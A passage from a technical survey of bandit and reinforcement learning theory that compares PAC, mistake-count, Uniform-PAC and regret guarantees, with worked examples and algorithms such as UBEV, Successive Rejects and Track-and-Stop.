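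Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for standard elimination algorithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in every round t is at most of order √(K log(Kt/δ)/t). They also extend the approach to reinforcement learning, where a learner cannot try 2⁵⁰ policies one by one. Their algorithm uses the same data to estimate the value of every policy, and it eliminates policies in phases. Its loss in episode t shrinks like 1/√t, but it must enumerate all deterministic policies, so it is practical only for tiny problems.

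### Counting mistakes

An older meaning of "PAC" applies to learners that run forever and never output a final decision. A round is an ε-mistake if the learner's suboptimality in that round exceeds ε, and N(ε) is the number of ε-mistakes over the infinite run. A learner satisfies mistake-count PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) is at most a bound F polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ).

In *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), Sukenik and Merlis trace the criterion to Kakade's 2003 thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. Strehl and Littman used it in 2008 to analyse model-based interval estimation, an optimistic algorithm for Markov decision processes, and published a broader analysis with Li in 2009.

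Each of the two kinds of PAC guarantee can be converted into the other. Explore-then-commit turns a guarantee on the final output into a bound on the number of mistakes, because with probability at least 1 − δ all the ε-mistakes fall within the first C/ε² rounds. Conversely, if at most F of T rounds are mistakes, a decision drawn at random from the run is a mistake with probability at most F/T. With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, F = C/ε² = 1,000, so after 20,000 rounds this probability is at most 5 percent, plus the probability δ that the mistake bound fails. The regret bound √(10T) alone requires 400,000 rounds for a 5 percent failure rate.

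A mistake bound still implies little about regret. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, consider a learner that plays the worst decision for C/ε² rounds and then plays a decision exactly ε below the best forever. This learner satisfies the mistake bound, and its regret is about C/ε² + εT, essentially the sum that explore-then-commit minimises. So no analysis can derive a better rate than T^(2/3) from a bound of this form, and even that rate holds only when T is of order 1/ε³. If this learner keeps ε = 0.027 for 10 million rounds with C = 10, its regret is about 285,000, while √(CT) is 10,000.

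This behaviour is common in practice because many algorithms with mistake bounds deliberately stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy. In some problems T^(2/3) is the best rate that any learner can achieve, but in an ordinary bandit a better rate is possible, and T^(2/3) arises only because the guarantee is weak.

Low regret doesn't limit the number of mistakes either. The learner described earlier, which plays the worst decision in every square-numbered round, has regret of order √T but makes infinitely many mistakes. Dann and colleagues show that the same can happen under any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly. For example, a learner that plays the worst decision only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on has regret of at most 7 after a million rounds, but it never stops making mistakes. Regret is also the same whether 100 patients each suffer a loss of 1 or 10,000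 patients each suffer a loss of 0.01.

### Why a finite mistake count conflicts with low expected regret

The three arms with means 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 illustrate the conflict. Suppose a learner pulls each arm 300 times and then commits to the arm with the highest average. In 99.3 percent of runs it makes exactly 600 mistakes, all during exploration. In most of the other runs it commits to the middle arm and loses 0.1 per round from then on. Its expected regret after T rounds is therefore about 90 + 0.00067 (T − 900). This is only about 760 after a million rounds, but it grows linearly with T. Exploring longer reduces the slope but cannot bring it to zero.

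Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret for all T and a finite mistake bound for small ε on every two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1.

The proof compares two bandits. Arm 1 has mean 0.55 in both, while arm 2 has mean 0.5 in bandit A and 0.6 in bandit B, so arm 2 is better only in B. Suppose that in bandit A, with probability 0.95, the learner pulls arm 2 at most 20 times over an infinite run.

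Rewards from arm 1 are equally likely in bandits A and B. A reward of 1 from arm 2 is more likely in B, and a reward of 0 is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely as in A. Given the same history, the learner chooses each arm with the same probability in both. Any sequence of pulls and rewards with at most 20 pulls of arm 2 is therefore at least 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115 times as likely in B as in A.

So in bandit B, with probability at least 0.95 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.011, the learner pulls the better arm at most 20 times and loses 0.05 in each remaining round. Its expected regret is at least about 0.00055 (T − 20). The same argument gives linear regret for any finite number of pulls and any positive probability, although the slope may be much smaller. A learner with sublinear expected regret on B must therefore, with probability 1, pull arm 2 infinitely often on A, and each of those pulls is a mistake of size 0.05.

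The conflict arises for a single algorithm that runs forever. A learner that knows the horizon T can avoid it, because it can explore until its chance of failure is 1/T and then stop exploring.

The conflict also doesn't arise for a PAC guarantee on a final output. UCB has sublinear expected regret, and the standard regret-to-PAC conversion gives a good final decision from its run. He, Zhou and Gu (2021) point out in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the conversion creates a new algorithm. That algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds and outputs one decision, which is wrong with probability at most δ. If someone then plays that decision forever, expected regret grows linearly, as the theorem requires, but the PAC guarantee doesn't cover those rounds.

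#### A way out for randomised learners

The step from "infinitely many pulls" to "infinitely many mistakes" relies on the learner picking its arm deterministically given the data. Sukenik and Merlis instead count a round as a mistake when the mean loss of the learner's distribution over arms exceeds ε.

To see why this helps, suppose an inferior arm has gap Δ and the learner pulls it with probability 1/(Δ²t) in round t, once t is large enough for this to be at most 1. The sum of 1/t diverges, so the learner pulls the arm infinitely often and keeps gathering evidence. The mean loss in round t is 1/(Δt), which falls below ε after 1/(Δε) rounds, so the learner makes finitely many mistakes if a mistake is a round with mean loss above ε.

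Thompson sampling behaves similarly. It draws a plausible mean for each arm from a probability distribution based on the data and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Sukenik and Merlis prove that its expected number of ε-mistakes is at most of order K³/ε², while the lower bound for any algorithm is of order K/ε². On a fixed bandit, this number grows only like 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, as ε shrinks. They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can keep the expected number of ε-mistakes finite on every bandit with rewards of 0 or 1.

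Knowing ε in advance makes the task easier. One algorithm for this case eliminates arms, then plays the arm with the best average, except that with probability ε/4 it picks an arm at random. On a fixed bandit, its expected number of mistakes grows only with log(1/ε).

Whether this workaround is satisfactory depends on the application. If a mistake means that an actual patient receives the worse treatment, the two-arm argument also applies to randomised learners, and infinitely many patients will receive the worse treatment.

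### Uniform-PAC and the regret integral

A learner is Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound N(ε) ≤ F(ε) holds for all ε > 0 simultaneously. Dann and colleagues introduced this guarantee because it prevents the learner from remaining suboptimal by a fixed ε indefinitely. If F(ε) is finite for every ε, the learner's suboptimality converges to zero in every run where the bounds hold.

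It also implies low regret. Suppose a learner loses 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 in four rounds, for a total of 1.1. The number of rounds with a loss above ε is 3 when ε is below 0.3, and 1 when ε is between 0.3 and 0.5. The area under this count is 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.1, the same total. In general, the regret over T rounds is the integral over ε of the number of rounds with a loss above ε. That number is at most T and at most F(ε), so with rewards between 0 and 1,

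Reg(T) ≤ ∫₀¹ min(T, F(ε)) dε.

When F(ε) = C/ε², the two limits, T and C/ε², are equal at ε = √(C/T). Below that point the integral is T × √(C/T) = √(CT). Above it, the integral of C/ε² is √(CT) − C. The total is less than 2√(CT), or about 6,300 for C = 10 and T = 1,000,000. When F(ε) = C/ε, the same calculation gives C(1 + ln(T/C)), or about 125 for the same C and T.

| Guarantee, with C = 10 | Largest regret it allows after 1,000,000 rounds | Mistakes worse than 0.1 over an endless run |
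|---|---|---|
| At most C/ε² mistakes, for ε = 0.027 only | 41,000 | at most 13,600 |
| Regret at most √(CT) for every T | 3,200 | no limit |
| At most C/ε² mistakes, for every ε | 6,300 | at most 1,000 |

Dann and colleagues prove a version with logarithmic factors. If F(ε) is C₁/ε + C₂/ε² up to logarithms, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret for every T is at most √(C₂T) + C₁ + C₂, also up to logarithms. This does not bound expected regret, because the learner may fail completely in the remaining runs. Sukenik and Merlis apply the same integral to the expected number of mistakes, which does bound expected regret. If that number is at most C/ε², the expected regret is at most 2√(CT).

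The integral also appears as a theorem in Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The theorem is correct, but the informal explanation after it wrongly treats each ε-mistake as adding at most ε to the regret. By definition, an ε-mistake adds more than ε. In the example above, counting ε per mistake and integrating would give a regret of about 63, far less than a Uniform-PAC learner can incur.

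A Uniform-PAC guarantee still allows bad decisions late in the run, as long as they are rare. Liu and colleagues prove that on some two-armed bandits, lil'UCB, an optimistic algorithm with a near-optimal Uniform-PAC bound, plays the inferior arm in a round t where the loss is of order t^(−1/4) or more. Elimination algorithms, by contrast, guarantee a loss of order t^(−1/2) in every round, up to logarithmic factors.

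### Confidence bounds that hold forever

Ordinary UCB is not Uniform-PAC because of the ln t in its margin, √(2 ln t / n). While the learner doesn't pull an arm, its pull count n stays fixed and ln t keeps growing, so the margin eventually exceeds any gap. For example, if an arm with a gap of 0.1 has been pulled 5,000 times, its margin reaches 0.1 when ln t = 25, at around round 70 billion, and the learner then pulls it again. The learner keeps returning to the arm forever, at longer and longer intervals.

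A margin that depends only on n avoids this problem. As long as the confidence intervals hold, an optimistic learner incurs regret of at most twice the pulled arm's margin in each round, so it never pulls an arm again once enough pulls have shrunk that arm's margin below half its gap.

Such intervals must be valid for every n at once. A margin of a fixed multiple of 1/√n is too narrow, because random fluctuations will eventually carry the average further than that from the true mean. One remedy is to let the interval after n pulls fail with probability proportional to δ/n². These probabilities sum to a constant multiple of δ, and the margin grows only to order √(ln n / n), which is enough for Uniform-PAC.

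The law of the iterated logarithm gives a narrower margin. Under this law, the average of n independent draws strays from its mean by an amount of order √(ln ln n / n) infinitely often. Confidence intervals can shrink at this rate, but no faster, and still hold for all n. The iterated logarithm grows very slowly. At n = 1,000,000, ln n is 13.8 and ln ln n is 2.6. With a margin of √((2 ln ln n + 5)/n), an arm with a gap of 0.1 needs about 3,700 pulls before the learner abandons it for good.

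These margins also explain the conflict with expected regret. If the margin depends only on n, some interval fails with a fixed probability of up to δ, and the learner may then never pull the best arm again. The ln t in UCB's margin prevents this because it keeps growing, so the learner eventually returns to every arm.

#### UBEV

Dann and colleagues use iterated-logarithm margins in UBEV, an optimistic algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning. UBEV counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step and keeps the average reward and the observed frequencies of next states. Before every episode, it works backwards from the last step. At each state it adds a margin to the estimated reward and another to the estimated value of the next state, then picks the action with the highest total. With n observations of that state, action and step, the margin on the reward is

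√((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n).

The margin on the next state's value is the same number multiplied by the number of steps remaining. Adding this margin directly to the next state's value, instead of adding a margin to each transition probability separately, reduces the sample complexity by a factor of S.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which UBEV is more than ε suboptimal is at most of order

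(SAH⁴/ε²) · min(1 + εS²A, S)

for every ε, up to logarithmic factors. Here each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode can earn up to H. The regret after T episodes is at most of order H²(√(SAT) + S³A²), again up to logarithms. UBEV was the first algorithm with a nontrivial Uniform-PAC bound.

No algorithm can guarantee fewer than about SAH³/ε² episodes in this setting. UBEV's bound matches this up to a factor of H and logarithms, but only when ε is below about 1/(S²A), which is 0.005 with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps. At ε = 0.1, the second factor in UBEV's bound is 10 instead of about 1, so the bound is 12.5 million episodes before constants and logarithms.

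In simulations on random problems with 5, 50 and 200 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, UBEV learned faster than UCBVI-1, which differs from it mainly in using the wider logarithmic margins. Several older algorithms with PAC guarantees could not run as designed. For example, UCFH would not have changed its policy in 10 million episodes with 5 states, so the experimenters shortened its waiting times by a factor of a million. That change voids its guarantee, but the need for it shows how far worst-case constants can be from usable ones.

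### Policy certificates

A Uniform-PAC bound limits the number of bad episodes but does not identify them. A doctor using such an algorithm would want a warning before a bad episode starts. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) therefore require the learner to output, before each episode, an interval that contains the expected total reward of the policy it is about to play and an upper limit on that policy's suboptimality. They call these outputs certificates. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them must be correct.

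An optimistic learner can easily compute a certificate from upper and lower bounds like those in Kaufmann's stopping rule. It subtracts the lower bound on its policy's value from the upper bound on the best achievable value.

A learner could satisfy the definition trivially by always announcing the largest possible loss. To rule this out, the paper also requires a bound F(ε) on the number of episodes whose certificate exceeds ε, for every ε. This requirement implies all the other guarantees:

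- The true suboptimality is never above the certificate, so the learner is Uniform-PAC with the same F, and the regret bound follows from the integral.
- Within F(ε) + 1 episodes, at least one certificate is at most ε. If every episode poses the same problem, the learner can output that episode's policy as its final decision. This needs no random draw and no separate test.

The drawback is that the learner has to maintain valid lower limits as well as upper ones. In problems with finitely many states and actions, this turned out to help, because optimistic margins depend on how uncertain the value of the next state is, and the distance between the two limits measures that uncertainty. When transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, the resulting algorithm, ORLC, issues a certificate larger than ε in at most about SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε episodes, ignoring logarithms. Its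 regret over T episodes is of order √(SAH²T) + S²AH³. The certificate bound matches the lower bound once ε is below about 1/(SH), and the regret bound does so once T is above about S³AH⁴. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, this means an ε below 0.02 and more than 1.25 million episodes.

Certificates are especially useful when the problem changes from one episode to the next. In a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, the rewards depended on a 10-dimensional description of each customer or patient, which the learner saw before acting. Halfway through 4 million episodes, the experimenters changed the distribution of these descriptions. The learner's true suboptimality and its certificates both jumped. Their correlation was 0.94, although the learner never observes its true suboptimality.

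The algorithm in that experiment has a weaker guarantee than ORLC. That guarantee bounds the sum of the certificates, which implies a regret bound, but large certificates can recur forever because the algorithm's confidence sets widen with time, much like UCB's margins.

### Uniform-PAC with many states

Bounds that grow with the number of states are too loose to be useful when there are millions of states. A common alternative is to describe each state-action pair by d known features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Optimistic algorithms for this setting usually fit one regression to all past data and use a confidence margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so they fail to be Uniform-PAC for the same reason as UCB.

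He and colleagues solve this by dividing the data into levels. Each new observation goes to the lowest level l at which its uncertainty, given the data already there, exceeds 2^(−l). Only finitely many observations can be that uncertain, so each level's size is bounded and its margin never has to grow with time. Every level gives a valid upper limit on the value of an action, and the learner uses the smallest.

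For linear bandits whose available actions change from round to round, this gives at most about d²/ε² mistakes for every ε, ignoring logarithms. The regret integral then gives regret of about d√T, which matches the lower bound. For reinforcement learning, the algorithm FLUTE makes at most about d³H⁵/ε² mistakes. Its regret after T steps (not episodes) is of order √(d³H⁴T). LSVI-UCB, the earlier algorithm it builds on, has regret smaller by a factor of √H but is not Uniform-PAC. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) studies the same question for more general model classes. The eluder dimension measures, roughly, how many surprising observations a learner can encounter before the data determine the model.

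Steier describes Uniform-PAC as the link between PAC and regret analysis and recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is below the tolerable loss. The survey lists Uniform-PAC guarantees for kernel methods and over-parameterised models, such as large neural networks, as an open problem. Existing results assume that the function class is Bellman-complete, meaning that computing the value one step earlier from any value function in the class gives another function in the class. Practitioners can rarely check this condition, and Steier calls for guarantees whose assumptions they can test on data.

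## How far do the two goals diverge in multi-armed bandits?

On the hardest K-armed bandits, achieving low regret and making a good final decision take the same number of rounds, up to constant factors. But on any fixed bandit, the two goals conflict in the long run. Low regret requires playing bad arms rarely, and a learner that plays them rarely is slow to correct an early mistake about which arm is best.

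### The worst cases agree

The same bandit instances give the lower bound for both goals. Suppose that K arms each give reward 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0, except for one unknown arm whose probability is 1/2 + ε. Detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² pulls of that arm. Over T rounds the average arm gets only T/K pulls, so if ε is a small multiple of √(K/T), most arms get too few pulls for the learner to detect a higher probability. If the better arm is one of these, the learner behaves almost as if all arms were equal. It usually outputs a wrong arm, which is suboptimal by ε, and it spends most rounds on wrong arms, each of which adds ε to the regret. Final suboptimality is therefore at least of order √(K/T) and regret at least of order √(KT).

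Both rates are achievable. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, a survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), describes the MOSS algorithm, whose regret is at most a constant times √(KT), without UCB's extra factor of √(log T). The arm MOSS played in a uniformly random round then has expected final suboptimality of order √(K/T), so in the worst case regret-to-PAC conversion loses only a constant factor. With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, √(KT) is 1,000 and √(K/T) is 0.01.

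Learners that ignore regret do no better in the worst case. Bubeck and colleagues bound the expected final suboptimality of the even split by 2√(K ln K/(T + K)), which has an extra factor of √(ln K). *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) removes that factor with a variant of Sequential Halving, an algorithm that repeatedly drops the worse half of the arms.

The best possible sample complexity for finding an ε-optimal arm among K arms with probability at least 1 − δ is of order (K/ε²) log(1/δ). *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2002) gives an algorithm that achieves it. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that no sampling rule can do better by more than a constant factor.

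The naive method pulls every arm equally often until all K averages are accurate, which takes (K/ε²) log(K/δ) pulls. Median Elimination avoids the log K by working in phases, each of which pulls every surviving arm equally often and drops the half with the lower averages. It only needs some good arm to finish in the top half, so not every average has to be accurate. If that arm's own average is accurate, it can drop out only when about half of the arms are badly overestimated, and the probability of this does not grow with K. Later phases need more pulls per arm, but the number of arms halves each time, so the total stays of order K/ε².

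With 1,000 arms and δ = 0.05, ln(K/δ) is 9.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, but the constants in Median Elimination are so large that the naive method needs fewer pulls for any realistic number of arms.

### What low regret requires on a fixed bandit

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved how rarely a low-regret learner can play a bad arm. Their result, in the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present, covers arms that pay 0 or 1. It assumes that on every such bandit, the learner's expected number of pulls of each inferior arm grows more slowly than any power of T. Then the learner must pull an inferior arm with mean μ at least about

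ln T / kl(μ, μ*)

times in expectation as T grows, where μ* is the best mean and

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly data from an arm with mean p rule out the mean q.

The proof compares two bandits, like the earlier proof that a finite mistake count conflicts with low expected regret. Suppose a learner pulled an inferior arm only half as often as the formula requires. If that arm's mean were raised to just above μ*, the data the learner saw would become less likely by a factor of only about e^(−½ ln T) = 1/√T. So with probability of order 1/√T, the learner sees much the same data on the new bandit, hardly ever pulls what is now the best arm, and wastes nearly all T rounds. Its expected number of wasted rounds is therefore of order √T, which the assumption rules out.

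For the three arms with means 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the divergences are 0.0204 and 0.0811. A low-regret learner must therefore pull the middle arm about 49 ln T times and the worst arm about 12 ln T times, so its regret is at least about 7.4 ln T. Over a million rounds, that is about 677 pulls of the middle arm, compared with 333,333 under an even split. The KL-UCB algorithm, which computes its upper confidence bounds from the same divergence, matches this lower bound.

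### Lower regret, worse final decision

Bubeck and colleagues prove that such frugality has a price. Let g(T) be a function such that, on every K-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, the learner's expected regret is at most a constant times g(T). The constant may differ between bandits. Take any K ≥ 3 means that are all different and all below 1. Then there is a constant D, and a way of assigning these means to the arms, for which

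E[Risk(T)] ≥ (Δ/2) e^(−D·g(T)),

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. This holds for every output rule.

The proof considers runs in which the best and worst arms have both returned only zeros. If the best arm has mean μ₁ and the learner pulls it N times, it returns only zeros with probability (1 − μ₁)^N. The regret guarantee keeps N small in these runs because it must also hold on the bandit where that arm always returns 0 and is therefore a bad arm. The same reasoning applies to the worst arm, so both return only zeros with probability at least e^(−D·g(T)). The learner then cannot tell them apart, and for at least half of the possible assignments of means to arms, it fails to output the best one and loses at least Δ.

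Each condition has a purpose. Without the freedom to reassign the means, a learner that always outputs arm 1 would be a counterexample whenever arm 1 happened to be the best. An arm with mean 1 never gives a reward of 0. With only two arms, there is no third arm to make pulling the apparently worthless ones increase regret.

UCB's regret on a fixed bandit grows like ln T, so the bound becomes a power of T and UCB's final suboptimality falls at best polynomially. The even split's final suboptimality falls exponentially. No learner's can fall faster than exponentially, because regret never exceeds T and g(T) = T is therefore always a valid choice. Regret between these extremes gives an intermediate limit, such as e^(−D√T) for a learner with regret of order √T on each fixed bandit.

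The trade-off also appears within the UCB family. With a margin of √(α ln t / n) and the most-played arm as output, Bubeck and colleagues bound the expected final suboptimality by

(K/(α − 1)) · (T/K − 1)^(−2(α − 1))

for α > 1, once T is large enough for the gaps. Raising α from 2 to 4 changes the decay from T⁻² to T⁻⁶, but it roughly doubles the logarithmic term in the regret bound.

### One bandit at two horizons

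The theorem applies as T goes to infinity, but UCB can do much better than the other learner at finite T. Consider 20 arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, one always gives 0.5, and the other 18 always give 0. Both learners output the arm with the highest average reward, and UCB uses the margin √(2 ln t / n).

After 1,000 rounds, the even split has pulled each arm 50 times. It outputs the 0.5 arm if the best arm has given a reward on fewer than 25 of its 50 pulls, and half the time if the best arm has done so on exactly 25. The total probability that it outputs the 0.5 arm is 0.078.

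UCB pulls each of the 18 poor arms only about 20 to 26 times. It outputs the wrong arm only if the best arm's average falls to 0.5. The two leading arms would then have equal averages and equal upper limits, so UCB would have pulled each about 266 times. The probability that 266 pulls of the best arm average 0.5 or less is about 0.0005.

| Rounds | Learner | Regret | Probability of outputting the wrong arm |
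|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Even split | 545 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | UCB | about 260 | about 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | Even split | 54,500 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 100,000 | UCB | about 830 | at least 10⁻³⁷ |

After 100,000 rounds the order has reversed. If the best arm gives no reward in its first 93 pulls, its upper limit is √(2 ln 100,000 / 93) ≈ 0.498, which is below 0.5, so UCB never pulls that arm again within the horizon. A run of 93 zeros has probability 0.4⁹³, or about 10⁻³⁷. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) uses the same argument for a similar bandit. The even split keeps pulling the arm however badly it starts, so early bad luck averages out.

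By a rough estimate, the two learners are level at about 70,000 rounds, when both probabilities are below 10⁻³⁰, so with the wide margin UCB's disadvantage has no practical importance here. A narrower margin increases the disadvantage. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that logarithmic regret is still possible with margins only just wider than √(ln t / (2n)). Such a margin cuts regret after 100,000 rounds from about 830 to about 220, but 24 zeros in a row are then enough to make UCB stop pulling the best arm. The probability of this is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, still tiny but 27 orders of magnitude larger than with the wide margin.

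The 20-arm simulations by Bubeck and colleagues show the same pattern, with UCB ahead at moderate horizons. They ran two experiments, each averaged over 10,000 runs. In one, the even split was competitive for up to about 80 rounds, or four pulls per arm, before UCB took the lead. The other had one best arm, one arm with gap Δ and 18 arms with gap 2Δ. In their analysis of that bandit, UCB reserves about 15 percent of the rounds for each of the two leading arms, compared with 5 percent under an even split. Neither experiment ran long enough for the even split to overtake UCB, and they note that by the time it does, the final suboptimality is often below computer precision.

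In the simulations, outputting the arm with the best average also worked better than outputting the most-played arm, although the proven bound for UCB is better for the most-played arm.

### Finding the best arm with a fixed budget

An even split wastes pulls on arms that are clearly bad, while UCB may give up on a good arm too soon. Best-arm identification algorithms try to avoid both problems. Audibert and colleagues study the fixed-budget version and bound the probability of outputting a wrong arm. Expected final suboptimality lies between Δ times this probability and the probability itself, so on a fixed bandit the two shrink at the same exponential rate.

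Their hardness measure is

H = Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²,

where Δᵢ is the gap of arm i, and the best arm counts with the gap to the runner-up. Each term is roughly the number of pulls needed to separate that arm from its closest relevant rival. On the three arms, H = 100 + 100 + 25 = 225. Finding the best arm takes of order H rounds, up to a factor of log K.

The even split instead needs on the order of K/Δ² rounds. In one of their test problems, the best arm has mean 0.5, the runner-up 0.48 and the other 18 arms 0.37, so H is about 6,100 while K/Δ² is 50,000.

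UCB-E explores more than UCB by replacing the ln t in UCB's margin with a constant a, making the margin √(a/n). With a = (25/36)(T − K)/H, the probability of error is at most 2TK exp(−(T − K)/(18H)), which falls exponentially. With a of order ln T, as in ordinary UCB, it falls only polynomially. But the best a depends on H, which the learner does not know. If the learner overestimates H, it explores too little and can abandon the best arm after a bad start, and if it underestimates H, it pulls bad arms too often.

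**Successive Rejects.** This algorithm doesn't need to know H. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases, pulls all surviving arms equally often in each phase and then drops the one with the lowest average. Write L for 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. By the end of phase k, every surviving arm has had about

(T − K) / (L(K + 1 − k))

pulls. The last two arms each receive about a share 1/(2L) of the budget. With three arms L is 4/3, so the best arm gets 37.5 percent of the pulls if it survives to the end. With 20 arms L is 3.10, so the best arm gets about 16 percent and the first arm to be dropped only 1.6 percent.

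On the three arms with 900 rounds, Successive Rejects pulls the two finalists 337 times each and the third arm 225 times. By the normal approximation, it outputs a wrong arm with probability about 0.0044, compared with 0.0067 for the even split.

The general bound on the probability of error of Successive Rejects is (K(K − 1)/2) exp(−(T − K)/(L·H₂)), where H₂ is the largest value of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎² and Δ₍ᵢ₎ is the gap of the i-th best arm. H₂ lies between H/log(2K) and H. Audibert and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds even for learners that know the list of means but not which arm has which. If all the means stay away from 0 and 1, some assignment of means to arms makes the probability of error at least exp(−cT/H₂) for a constant c and large T. The exponent for Successive Rejects is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, and Carpentier and Locatelli showed in 2016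 that this factor is sometimes unavoidable.

In all seven experimental settings, Successive Rejects made substantially fewer errors than the even split and Hoeffding Race, an older elimination method. A version of UCB-E that estimates H as it runs did better still but has no proven guarantee.

Successive Rejects requires T in advance, but *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) presents an algorithm that does not. Its error exponent matches the best possible rate in terms of H, and in experiments it outperformed fixed-budget methods that are given T.

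### Stopping once the answer is certain

In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) calculate exactly how many pulls the fixed-confidence version requires when δ is small, and what share of them each arm should receive.

Suppose the learner gives arm i a share wᵢ of its pulls. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ², the evidence that arm 1 is better than arm i grows in each round by

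(w₁wᵢ / (w₁ + wᵢ)) · Δᵢ² / (2σ²).

The learner is only as certain as its weakest comparison, so the best shares maximise the smallest of these numbers, which makes all the numbers equal. The inverse of that maximum is the characteristic time T*. Any method that is right with probability at least 1 − δ on every bandit needs at least T* · kl(δ, 1 − δ) pulls on average, which is close to T* ln(1/δ) for small δ. T* lies between 2σ²H and 4σ²H, so H again measures the difficulty to within a factor of 2.

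If the rewards of the three arms are treated as normal with variance 1/4, the optimal shares of pulls are 47, 46 and 7 percent, and T* is about 214. For δ = 0.01, this means at least about 965 pulls. The best arm doesn't always get the largest share. For 0/1 rewards with means 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, Garivier and Kaufmann calculate shares of 39, 42 and 19 percent.

Their algorithm, Track-and-Stop, works without knowing the means. In each round it calculates the shares of pulls that would be best if the current averages were the true means, then pulls the arm furthest behind its target. It also pulls any arm with fewer than about √t pulls, because a bad early average could otherwise make it abandon that arm. It stops when the evidence for the leading arm over every rival exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ). As δ goes to zero, the expected number of pulls approaches the lower bound.

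At δ = 0.01, the evidence on the three arms still takes about 3,000 pulls to reach the threshold, three times the lower bound. The simple confidence intervals in Jamieson's slides need about 9,300 pulls.

The four methods divide 900 rounds on the three arms very differently:

| Method | Pulls of the 0.6 arm | Pulls of the 0.5 arm | Pulls of the 0.4 arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 300 | 300 | 300 | 90 |
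| Successive Rejects | 337 | 337 | 225 | 79 |
| Best shares for fixed confidence | 422 | 418 | 60 | 54 |
| UCB | 579 | 212 | 109 | 43 |

Apart from rounding, only UCB divides its rounds among the arms in proportions that depend on the length of the run. The share it gives the best arm tends to 100 percent as the run gets longer, while the other methods keep using a fixed proportion of their rounds on inferior arms, so their regret grows in proportion to T. *SHPRR* (2026) studies a compromise in which the learner looks for the best arm under a cap on its accumulated loss.

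### Many good arms and few rounds

Identifying the best arm can be much harder than finding a good one. If the best arm has mean 0.6 and the runner-up 0.5999, H is over 200 million, but outputting the runner-up gives a final suboptimality of only 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues therefore analyse final suboptimality directly. They bound the probability that Sequential Halving outputs an arm more than ε worse than the best, for every ε at once, even though the algorithm does not take ε as input. Integrating this bound over ε gives a bound on expected final suboptimality.

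The algorithm divides the budget into about log₂ K equal stages. In each stage it pulls the surviving arms equally often and keeps the better half. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rounds it needs is log(1/δ) times

(1/g(ε/2)) · max i/Δ₍ᵢ₎²,

where g(ε/2) is the number of arms within ε/2 of the best and the maximum runs over arms more than ε worse. Having many good arms helps because the learner has to keep only one of them.

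For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 arms are within ε/4 of the best and the others are 1.25ε worse. The best possible rate is then (10/ε²) log(1/δ), compared with (1,000/ε²) log(1/δ) for the hardest bandits with 1,000 arms.

If the gaps follow a power law, Δ₍ᵢ₎ = (i/K)^a with a > 1/2, the number of rounds needed to reach accuracy ε is of order (1/ε²) log(1/δ) and does not depend on K. Zhao and colleagues show that ratings from a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest fit such a curve well. But a learner with low regret must eventually pull each inferior arm about ln T times, so its long-run regret grows at least in proportion to K.

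When there are fewer rounds than arms, the learner can't try every arm. Zhao and colleagues handle this case by running Sequential Halving on increasingly large random subsets of the arms.

*Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) studies a learner that starts with a known probability distribution over each arm's mean, explores for a fixed number of rounds and then makes one final choice. Playing the arm with the highest Gittins index, a score computed for each arm, is optimal for discounted total reward but not for this goal. Guha gives an efficient algorithm that achieves at least 0.43 of the best possible value.

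Guha also shows that final suboptimality can be misleading when the budget is small. In one example, the optimal policy and a policy that inspects only one arm have the same limiting final suboptimality, 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63, yet the one-arm policy obtains only a fraction of order 1/T of the optimal policy's value. Both policies fall so far short of the best arm that comparing them with it does not show the difference between them.

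### Infinitely many arms

When the arms are points in a continuous space, such as doses or prices, a learner may not be able to achieve either goal. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for any family of environments, some learner can make average regret go to zero if and only if some learner can make final suboptimality go to zero.

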